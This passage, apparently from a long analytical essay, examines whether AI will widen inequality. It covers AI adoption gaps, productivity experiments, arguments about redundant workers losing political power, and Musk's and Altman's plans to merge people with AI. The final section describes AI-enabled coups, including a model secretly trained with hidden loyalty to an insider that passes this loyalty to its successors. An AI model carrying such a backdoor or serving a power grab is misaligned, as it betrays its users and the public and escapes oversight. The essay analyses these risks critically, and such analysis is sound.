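Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio has barely changed, so use is growing at about the same proportional rate in both groups. The South isn't catching up by either measure. It gained 0.8 points in the second quarter, a pace at which it would take about four years to reach the North's present level. Anyone with a connection can use an open model that trails the frontier by three months, but the poorer half of the world is years behind in using AI at all.

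Price can't explain most of this, because several good chatbots have free versions. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists causes including weak electricity supplies, poor connections and a shortage of skills, and recommends that developing countries adapt small, affordable models to local languages and needs. Ting's remark about slow data networks has held up well. National wealth isn't decisive either. In the second quarter, only 33.0 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 40.6 per cent in South Korea and 64.3 per cent in Singapore. The United States ranked 21st, although it builds most of the leading models.

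These figures count anyone who has used AI. A student who once asked a free chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who runs Fable all day, so the gap in what people get from AI is probably larger than the gap in the table.

### Who gains most from the same AI?

Two people with the same AI may still get different results. If the AI helps less skilled people more, cheap access would narrow existing gaps even without making everyone equal. Buchanan expected drugs to work this way, helping people with poor memories more than people with good ones.

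Early experiments with AI mostly found that it helped less skilled workers more than highly skilled ones. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34 per cent, while the most experienced hardly improved. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, those who had started in the weaker half improved by about 43 per cent with AI, and those in the stronger half by 17 per cent.

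Otis and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave AI business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya. On average the advice had no significant effect on revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. The results probably differ because customer-support agents meet the same problems again and again, so an AI can pass on what the best agents would say, whereas an entrepreneur who receives ten plausible suggestions has to know which to ignore. Something similar may be true of programming, where a study of more than 160,000 software developers by Daniotti and colleagues (2026) found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. More capable students also benefited more from AI in a university debating competition, where one side's gain is the other side's loss.

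These studies mostly compare people who already do similar work, and an employer has usually selected them for it. Cruces and colleagues wanted a wider range of education, so in late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina. People in the less educated group had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of any further degree. Everyone received the same email from an imaginary boss and had to use several documents to work out what had gone wrong in a business, then write a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with the less educated group without AI set at zero.

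| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |

AI helped both groups and closed three-quarters of the gap between them. In the chat logs, the more educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organised the work better, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

The diagonals of this table, which compare people who have AI with people who don't, matter more for the fear of an enhanced elite. If only the more educated people had AI, they would be 1.38 standard deviations ahead, two and a half times their lead when nobody had it. Less educated people with AI would also be well ahead of graduates without it. In this task, AI mattered more than education, so a technology that narrows gaps when everyone has it can widen them considerably while only some people have it.

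Participants then answered follow-up questions without the assistant. The less educated people who had used it scored slightly higher than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations, so they had learned something. But they were again 0.20 standard deviations behind the more educated people who had used it. Scores were substantially higher only among participants who had both relied heavily on the AI and worked hard on the task themselves. Most of the equality therefore came from the tool and would last only as long as people could keep using it.

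The exercise took about 21 minutes and required no specialist knowledge, which probably made it easier for the AI to make the results more equal. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a longer test with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group did better on average in the final exam. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained most. Students who were good at questioning the AI and checking its answers gained most, while those who were bad at it gained little or even did worse.

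This is fairly encouraging for people who worry about a hereditary elite, because money doesn't directly buy skill at using a chatbot, and teachers can probably improve it. In the experiment, some of the beginners received a map of the main concepts and the order in which to study them, and results became less unequal. But the students rated their own skill with AI in a survey beforehand, so the measure may partly reflect confidence.

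All of these findings could change as AI improves. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which the effect on inequality depends on which tasks AI can do and on whether people who are good at one task are also good at the others. So better AI could narrow the gaps between workers for a while and widen them later, or the reverse. The experiments also compare people with AI to people without it. None gave some participants a model like Ember and others one like Fable, a comparison that would be much closer to the future Ting described.

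## Would people who are no longer needed lose political power?

People whose implants or AI models are a few years behind may still live well, and they can still vote. But Harari thinks they would lose their influence if nobody needed their work. "Governments didn't educate and vaccinate to be nice," he writes in Nation's *Is inequality about to get worse?*, a reprint of an article for the BBC. In his view, governments needed soldiers and factory workers, and they may stop providing this care when they no longer need them. This could happen even if nobody had a brain implant.

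### How being needed turns into power

An employer who depends on workers has to take seriously the threat that they will stop working. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers is in a similar position. This gives ordinary people bargaining power, which they can use to win higher wages, public services and the vote. Once machines can replace these people, the threat is no longer effective, and employers and governments have less reason to maintain the concessions they made.

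Harari uses transport as an example in *We can witness the most unequal societies in history*, a reprint of his 2017 Guardian essay. Britain's truck, taxi and bus drivers can shut down the whole transport system by going on strike. If one corporation ran every vehicle by algorithm, a handful of billionaires would hold the power that thousands of drivers used to share. The drivers would then depend on an elite's goodwill, which might last for decades and then fail in a crisis.

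Bargaining power could also fall faster than employment. If driverless lorries carried half the freight, a drivers' strike that once emptied the shops would leave them half stocked, and managers could use the driverless lorries for food and medicine. Half the drivers would still have jobs, but their union would have lost most of its bargaining power. Harari wrote in the Atlantic that it "is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation", presumably because exploited people can withhold their labour.

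But being needed gives people power only if they can refuse. Caribbean plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and used violence to stop them from bargaining. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, labour became scarce across the continent. English peasants gradually escaped serfdom, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants more tightly to the land. So dependence on workers doesn't guarantee them rights, though Harari's claim is about whether rights can survive without that dependence.

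### Soldiers and schoolchildren

The history of taxation supports the military part of his argument. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries. They found that extending the vote did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich, whereas fighting a war with a mass army raised them a great deal. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Countries that didn't mobilise for the First World War raised their top rates far less.

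Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to an argument about fairness. People thought that if the state conscripted poor men's lives, it should also conscript rich men's money. They could make this argument only because the state needed soldiers. In a 2014 study with Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage examined the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways made mass armies possible, while precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. This fits Harari's account of why the age of the masses began and why it might end.

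However, the rest of the welfare state did not shrink as mass armies did. Public social spending in rich OECD countries rose from about 15 per cent of economic output in 1980 to about 21 per cent in 2022, while many of them ended conscription. Ageing populations explain much of the increase, and the former conscripts were still workers and voters, but people in these countries have kept services such as hospitals decades after losing most of their military value.

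Harari's account of schooling is weaker. England didn't make school attendance compulsory everywhere until 1880, about a century into the Industrial Revolution, so its factory owners had evidently managed without it. Prussia ordered compulsory schooling in 1763, when it had few factories. Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist, finds that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schools after rebellions and civil wars, to teach children obedience. That motive is also self-interested, but it is different from wanting skilled workers. A government with robot police might have less need for obedience, and so less need for schools that teach it.

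### The vote as a promise

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) summarises Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 model as a game between a rich elite that sets taxes and a poor majority that can revolt. When revolution threatens, the elite is willing to pay the poor not to revolt, but the poor expect the payments to stop once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of future payments believable, because the majority can then keep taxing the rich in quiet years.

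Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and the poor receive 30. A revolution would destroy 40 and leave the poor with the other 60, but revolution is possible in only one year out of five. In such a year, the rich promise to hand over 40 units annually, which would bring the poor to 70. But if the rich pay only when they are afraid, the poor can expect an average of 30 + 40/5 = 38, so they do better by revolting and getting 60. With the vote, the poor can take a transfer of 35 every year and have 65, which is more than they would get from a revolution. The rich keep 35 instead of nothing.

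If the rich now have a robot army that cuts the chance of a successful revolution to one in ten, and failed rebels get nothing, revolting is worth only 6 on average. The rich can then leave the poor at 30 without offering them anything. In a country where the poor already vote, though, the rich would first have to take the vote away, which Goldstein and Salib note would require a coup or very broad consent. The model therefore gives more reason to expect dictatorships to last than democracies to collapse, although the robots could also make a coup easier.

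Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) tested the theory on Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers burned hayricks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Aidt and Franck found that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform. The labourers influenced politics because they could do damage, even though farmers had come to need them less. But they didn't get the vote, which the Act gave mostly to the middle class.

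Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) doubt that fear was the main reason for reform in Britain. They argue that politicians with a small electorate buy support with favours to individuals, while those with a large electorate have to offer things that benefit many people. As cities grew, clean water and sewers became more valuable than favours, and much of the elite therefore gained from letting more people vote. Local spending on such public works did rise during the age of reform.

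An elite that valued democracy for its public services would want to keep it even if it had no use for workers. Cholera threatened rich households as well as poor ones, and a future epidemic might too. But the elite would have less reason to keep democracy if it could buy private substitutes for those services, and if it owned all the robots, it could buy many of them.

### What oil money does to governments

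Oil states come closest to testing whether people who are no longer needed lose political power, because their governments can fund themselves without most people's work. Political scientists call states funded this way rentier states. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy, even among countries with similar incomes.

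Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Many oil states were autocracies before drilling began. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears after the 1970s, when governments nationalised foreign companies' oil fields and kept more of the profits. If that is right, ownership matters as well as the amount of money, and AI companies are mostly privately owned.

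Some oil-rich governments have also provided far more than others for people they didn't need. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think credible threats of revolt explain why some oil rulers build welfare states, and Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion. Harari tends to treat care and political power as one thing, but a government can provide care while withholding power. Omanis received hospitals and schools but no power to remove the sultan.

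Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant, and its government still has to win elections. The country was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway isn't a full test, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of state revenue and Norwegians still go to work. But it does show that a government can receive a huge income from something other than its citizens' labour and still answer to them.

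### Pensioners and slaves

Rich countries already support millions of people whose labour they don't need. Since 2011, the British government has usually raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent. Between 2016 and 2020 it froze most benefits for people of working age, who contribute more to the economy than pensioners but are less likely to vote.

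Votes can't fully explain pension spending, because Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) found that democracies spend no more on pensions than otherwise similar dictatorships. Pensioners also have advantages that a redundant majority might lack. They paid taxes for decades, many own their homes, and nearly every younger voter expects to become a pensioner. People would feel less obliged in fairness to support a 25-year-old who had never been able to find work.

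Some groups won rights without being able to threaten much. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a petition with nearly 32,000 signatures, without a war or revolution. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, when the plantations were still profitable, as the historian Seymour Drescher showed. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year over about the next sixty years.

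Britain gave up slaves' forced labour at its own expense, which is hard to explain if governments act only on need. But moral argument took decades to succeed, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 helped by making slavery look harder to maintain. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it compensated the owners but not the slaves. The campaigners also had allies in Parliament. Moral argument could protect a majority that is no longer needed only if that majority kept such allies or the vote.

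### Three arguments about full automation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the bargaining-power argument to AI. In its account, people control society partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because governments and companies cannot function without their labour. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work, that money would no longer go mainly to workers, and governments would come to depend on taxing AI profits instead.

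Governments would also stop relying on human officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Elections might continue while politicians leave AI to advise them, draft laws and do much of the work of applying them. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of the money on politics and win rules that favour more automation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from a severe one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. None of this has to be planned, because companies and countries that kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't.

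Goldstein and Salib answer that voters do not want to starve and would vote for redistribution, especially if most of them had lost their jobs. The people who received that money would still be the main customers, so companies would still make what people want. They also think the comparison with rentier states is wrong. Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the theory of rentier states, was writing about income from abroad that only a few citizens help to collect, as when a Gulf government sells its own oil. A government that taxes privately owned AI companies depends on the citizens who own them. Even if one company owned all the AI, the majority could vote to tax or expropriate it.

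They are probably right about what voters would want. But the reply assumes that elections would still decide who governs and that the company would obey the winner, and both are in doubt. A government would find it harder to seize a company whose software runs the police and the tax office than to seize a railway.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a different objection, about who would lose power. It accepts that wages would disappear but points out that the income would go to whoever owns the machines, and by default those owners are human. Unless the AI systems pursue goals of their own, the heads of governments and leading AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and these leaders are few enough to make a deal. The likelier result is that everyone else loses power to a small group, close to the elite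 Harari now fears.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society heading for disaster without meaningful opposition. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organise, and their resistance can slow or redirect a technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect AI-run security forces to predict and stop it. Workers have the most leverage early, while employers and governments still need them, but they will use it only if they recognise the danger before they lose their jobs.

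*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) centres on a comparison between AI and oil. It argues that powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. Governments benefit financially from schools because educated people earn more and pay more tax. When the money comes from AI, that benefit disappears, and AI, unlike an oil field, does not run out. The paper suggests watching for government budgets that start to look like those of oil states. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022.

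The dispute over oil and democracy weakens this analogy, and so does Norway, which has oil wealth and remains a democracy. Drago and Laine acknowledge that good institutions can break the curse, but think few countries have institutions as good as Norway's and that building them quickly is hard. Their evidence supports a narrower warning, that automation looks most dangerous where governments already answer to few people and much less dangerous in established democracies, as long as they stay democratic.

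Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, focus more on wealth. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich save more and earn better returns, so inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. An extra hammer is worth little when every worker already has one, so as the rich bought more machines, the return on machines fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

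Full automation could make incomes far more unequal because wealth is already so unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved and invested equally well. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

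They are less pessimistic about politics. Redistribution should become easier in one respect, since governments would no longer have to worry about discouraging work. But robot factories can go anywhere, so a country that taxes them heavily may lose them unless other countries do the same. They also reject the idea that democracy must end once labour is no longer needed, because people can have power by being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction". The Swing rioters had some of the second kind. But it is an unattractive basis for citizenship, because a government that fears what any citizen could do with an engineered virus has a strong motive to watch everyone.

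Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour's share of income would fall to zero only in the extreme case that people have no comparative advantage in any task, or that capital keeps earning enough to justify more investment however much of it exists. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's machines obsolete, and investors have to make up for that loss. Capital's share might instead rise from 30 or 40 per cent to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there. A heavy tax on capital would then reduce investment and lower the wages of people who still had jobs.

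This is a good objection to treating full automation as the only case that matters. But it gives only limited reassurance about political power, because a share of income isn't the same as bargaining power. If workers still earned 30 per cent of national income but most of it went to a few hundred thousand specialists, the rest of the population could strike with almost no effect.

### Redundancy so far

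Call centres are a good place to look for redundancy, since chatbots can do much of their staff's work. According to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, global call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

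The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, is still hiring. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports the industry association's figure of 1.68 million full-time employees, up 4 per cent. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the wider outsourcing industry at about 1.9 million people in 2025, but identifies entry-level jobs as its weak point. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg) describes overseas call-centre employment as skyrocketing and quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is fuelling the expansion.

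These reports can all be roughly right. The global decline began in rich countries, and companies that close a call centre in Ohio may send the remaining work to Manila. The association also has an interest in reporting good news, and Revelio's global employment figures are estimates. At a decline of about 2 per cent a year, the workforce would take more than thirty years to halve, although better AI could speed this up.

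Slower hiring may matter more than layoffs at this stage. In *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* ("New recruits and call centres are at risk"), 이 (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs finding that job growth has slowed since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI automation, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States. This slowdown falls far short of Harari's useless class. Workers who leave call centres in middle-income countries often find other office or sales jobs, but Revelio Labs finds that these usually pay less. These workers are still employed but have less bargaining power.

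If the jobs in Manila do disappear, the workers there will be in much the same position as Harari's Bangladeshi textile workers. Like Harari, Trammell and Patel expect that full automation would stop poor countries from catching up through cheap labour. Filipinos can vote for redistribution in the Philippines, but they have no vote on how the United States taxes its AI companies or spends the revenue.

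## Would merger spread control of advanced AI or concentrate it?

Filipino workers who have no say over American AI companies might worry less if each had a powerful AI of their own. Musk proposes something close to this. Since 2017 he has recommended merger both to counter concentrated power and to keep up with machines. He argues that no small group can monopolise AI if everyone is joined to one. On this view, implants would stop an elite from forming, the opposite of what Harari feared.

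### Musk's plan

Musk explained his reasoning in interviews for *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 Wait But Why article. He expected AI to far surpass human intelligence, and he worried that a small group of people could monopolise it or that it could escape human control. His warnings had made no difference, so he had decided to help develop AI in a good way.

OpenAI, which Musk had founded with Altman as a non-profit, was one part of the plan. It would publish its discoveries, so that thousands of groups would be close to building a powerful AI by the time anybody succeeded. Musk compared having such an AI to being Superman. If everyone came from Krypton, he argued, there would be no problem, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster.

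Musk also saw Neuralink as a way to spread control of advanced AI. Everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, and the world would contain "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future". Anyone who used this power to attack others would face many opponents with similar powers. Musk thought a separate AI might pursue goals that harm people, whereas an AI joined closely enough to a person's brain would serve that person's wishes. He compared this to the way the cortex, which reasons, serves the limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger and fear.

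In August 2020 Musk described the goal as a future "controlled by the combined will of the people of Earth", a phrase CleanTechnica used as its headline. He didn't explain how the wills would combine. People want incompatible things, and giving them stronger tools doesn't settle who gets their way. Musk presents the plan as democratic, but influence among merged people could depend on whose AI was better, whereas an election gives everyone one vote regardless of ability.

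### Altman's version

Altman also wants to spread access, but his plan hardly depends on implants. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he puts alignment first, meaning that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. He says companies should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He expects good brain-computer interfaces eventually and thinks at least some people will "plug in", while many others live much as they do now.

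This avoids the problem of persuading billions of people to have brain surgery. But people can have access to AI without controlling it. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity, and he writes that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for nearly 20,000 queries. Almost everyone in a rich country can afford electricity too, yet customers don't run the grid, and the supplier can disconnect them. Altman calls the industry's product "a brain for the world". Billions of people renting time on that brain would be in a weaker position than Musk's billions of Supermen.

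The order of Altman's steps also matters, because handing out a superintelligence that nobody can steer would spread danger without giving more people control. Mowshowitz's reply, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman tries to reassure readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be.

### Thirty people and four billion

For Musk's plan to work, nearly everyone has to have a working implant, and the AI behind each implant has to be about as strong as the others. Defenders have to be able to stop attackers. Users, rather than the companies that supply the AI, have to control it. Merged people also have to outperform AI acting alone, because otherwise anyone who uses AI without merging people with it will win.

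Uptake is far below the level he needs. Just over 30 people have a Neuralink implant, and Silverman notes that even a successful pivotal trial wouldn't automatically let the company sell it. If the number of users doubled every year, it would take 27 years to reach four billion, about half the world's population.

Musk told Wait But Why in 2017 that people without disabilities might be able to use the device in eight to ten years. The writer Ramez Naam, whom the blog also interviewed, thought it might take 50 years for people to start getting implants for reasons other than disability. Musk saw the work as urgent and warned that superintelligence should not arrive too far ahead of an interface that merged people with AI.

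The Irish Times' *SpaceX and Tesla boards explore potential merger* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying in October that "we are pretty much in the superintelligence singularity", as a reason to combine two of his companies. He may be exaggerating, but if he is right, people will settle who controls superintelligence long before most of them could get an implant.

In a gradual rollout, one million people will merge before four billion can, and if the implants work as well as Musk hopes, those first users will be the small group of Supermen he warned about. If the implants work only slightly, early users pose little danger, but later users also get little protection from them. The plan also doesn't address people who don't want an implant, who would not be among the symbiotes who decide about the future.

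### Access by permission

Equal access to implants would not make people equally powerful if the AI behind them differed. If a company kept a fifth of its computers for its own AI and rented out the rest in equal shares to a billion customers, its AI would have 250 million times as much computing capacity as each customer's. If power depended only on computing capacity, 250 million customers would have to act together to match the company.

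Companies also decide who may use their best models, regardless of what a customer can pay. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Mythos is available only to cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations whose applications are approved. A modest research institute may therefore get access that a rich person without such an organisation can't buy.

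Laboratories keep some models to themselves, and customers can't use them. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to Retraction Watch. Open-weight models trail the best public models by about three months, and they trail these unreleased models by more. OpenAI's history also counts against Musk's plan, because the laboratory he helped found to share its discoveries now keeps the weights of its leading models private.

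There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and both plan to switch to newer standards in the first half of 2027. If a billion people had been joined to those models, someone could have found the same weaknesses and used them before anyone fixed them.

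This is a serious problem for Musk because two of his conditions conflict. Making everyone equally strong means giving potential attackers the strongest AI too, but withholding it for safety leaves a few companies and officials with abilities that nobody else can check.

### When everyone is Superman

Musk answers that the many people with good intentions would restrain the few with bad ones. This may work against some kinds of harm but not others. Seizing power takes time and has to overcome opposition, so millions of people with capable AIs might notice an attempt and resist it. But an engineered virus could spread before anybody knew who had released it.

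If a billion people merged with AI and one in a million of them wanted to cause mass harm, there would be 1,000 potential attackers. If each made one attempt a year with a 1 per cent chance of success, an average of ten would succeed each year. Defenders would have to stop all but one in 100,000 attempts to reduce that to one success a century. These numbers are invented, but they show that a large majority of well-meaning people doesn't guarantee safety when a single attacker can do great damage.

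Implants would also give attackers a new target. Wait But Why, which is generally enthusiastic about the idea, warns that a hacker might change a person's thoughts or vote without the person knowing. The article expects a large "brain security" industry to defend against such attacks, and predicts that people would still prefer that world to the world of 2017. That could be true of living standards, but it is less reassuring about elections, because voters who can't tell whether their opinions are their own can't be sure that their votes restrain anybody.

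### Who controls the interface

The supplier can undermine the plan without hacking, because it already has authorised access. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, argued in a 2026 column that a hybrid of human and machine intelligence could benefit both sides or be "parasitic on the part of a corporate giant". Olson thinks the outcome depends largely on who controls the interface.

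Part of this control comes from data. Marcello Ienca, who teaches AI ethics and neuroscience at the Technical University of Munich, told Olson that advertisers now infer people's intentions from what they do online. Brain data would let companies observe intentions and beliefs much more directly. Today's implants read a limited set of signals, mostly for movement and speech, so advertisers couldn't use them to read someone's beliefs. But a company that recorded even rough signals of interest or hesitation from a billion people would have an information advantage over them.

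Devices that send signals into the brain would give the supplier another kind of power. INBRAIN, a Barcelona company, develops implants that can change neural activity to treat Parkinson's and other diseases. Olson asks what would stop another company from using that ability for marketing. Neuralink also plans to stimulate the brain, with an implant called Blindsight. Musk said on 3 December that the first human implantation was coming soon, according to zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*. A camera will send images to the implant, which will stimulate the visual cortex to produce spots of light. Users will depend on the company's software for what they see, though this is a long way from planting opinions.

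Software updates can help users a great deal. About 85 per cent of the threads in Arbaugh's brain came loose within weeks of the operation, according to *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, a Current Affairs essay very hostile to Musk. Neuralink restored the implant's function by changing its software remotely. The same remote access would let a company add a feature that users didn't want, or take one away.

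A supplier can also harm the people who depend on it by ending support for its product, even if it never intends to abuse their dependence. More than 350 blind people gained partial vision from implants made by Second Sight, which later ran short of money, came close to bankruptcy and discontinued the product. Current Affairs reports that users lost the promised upgrades and had no one to repair their devices, and that some lost their artificial sight altogether.

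These powers would matter more over a person who had merged with AI in the way Musk wants, so that the AI felt like part of them. According to Wait But Why, a merged person whose AI solved a problem would think "I got it", as people do with ideas from their own cortex. Someone who reads a chatbot's advice on a screen knows where it came from and can ignore it. They would lose that protection if the advice arrived as their own thought. The closer the merger, the harder it would be to notice that the supplier had changed something.

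In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, Altman is more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. If billions of people consult the same few models, their opinions could drift in the same direction without anyone planning it.

If most people rented their AI from a few companies, that would weaken the checks and balances that Musk hopes for, because they work only if the AIs differ. Suppose each AI has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that turns it against its user. If a thousand teams each built their own, about 50 would turn and the other 950 could deal with them. If a thousand people all used copies of the same AI, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none turned and a 5 per cent chance that all did. A billion people who rent their AI from four companies have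 roughly four independent checks.

### One owner for the implant and the AI

A person who owned an implant and could connect it to any AI would have some protection, since a supplier that behaved badly would lose customers. Implants now work much like a computer mouse, so Arbaugh can use his with any program on his computer. In a speech quoted in Current Affairs, Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, described a closer connection for healthy people, who would talk to the latest AI model "at the speed of thought" and hear its answer through their earphones. A company that sells such a device may have good commercial reasons to choose which model it connects to.

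Musk could be that seller. He founded Neuralink, and his AI lab, xAI, is now part of SpaceX. eWeek's *Inside Elon Musk’s AI Ecosystem* describes a strategy of vertical integration, in which one group owns successive stages of a business. xAI supplies the models, the social network X supplies users, and Neuralink could one day supply the connection to the brain.

Public shareholders would have little influence over this. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, gives Class B shares ten votes each and Class A shares one, so someone who owned all the Class B shares could outvote everyone else with just over 9 per cent of the stock. Class B holders can also elect a majority of the board, and the filing states that Musk will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval. Michael Parekh's *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger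 Roadmap* (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes at 84 per cent, and at about 74 per cent in a combined SpaceX and Tesla if his special shares carried over.

Altman is also involved in both AI and brain interfaces, since he heads OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, in which OpenAI has invested. Neither arrangement proves bad intentions, and a rival could still sell an implant that works with every model. But the two best-known advocates of merger are in positions that could let them concentrate power, even though both say they want to spread it.

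### People who slow the machine down

Even if users controlled their AIs completely, they might lose to AIs that didn't wait for people. Experiments with human-AI teams suggest that people often make results worse on tasks where the AI is better. Wait But Why pointed out to Musk that a computer would still think much faster than a merged person. He replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct".

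More bandwidth between a user and an AI can remove little of the delay, because the user still needs time to judge each result. If an AI takes one second over each step of a job, and its user needs ten seconds to judge the result and two to transmit a decision, each step takes 13 seconds. An implant that made transmission instant would reduce this to 11. A job of 1,000 steps would then take about three hours instead of three hours and 37 minutes, while an AI working without human approval would finish in 17 minutes.

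People could save nearly all of that time by approving only the most important steps. But they could do that just as well with a keyboard. Governments could require human approval for decisions such as launching a weapon, so that nobody gained by skipping it. Such a rule would protect human control better than a faster connection between people and AI, if rival countries obeyed it too.

Musk's picture of an AI that serves its user's will has another problem. If the AI is far more intelligent than the user and its suggestions feel like the user's own ideas, an observer might struggle to tell which of the two is in charge. The user would still want things, but the AI would interpret those wants, work out what to do and perhaps influence what the user wanted next.

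### Seizing a country with AI

Musk's fear of a monopoly was reasonable, whatever the merits of his solution. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country. In the past, anyone who attempted this needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt failed if enough of them refused. AI that could do their jobs would make their refusal much less important.

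A head of state could openly replace these people with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone with enough access inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty. The leaders of a single AI project could also have far better help with strategy, hacking and weapons development than anyone outside it, including the authorities meant to restrain them.

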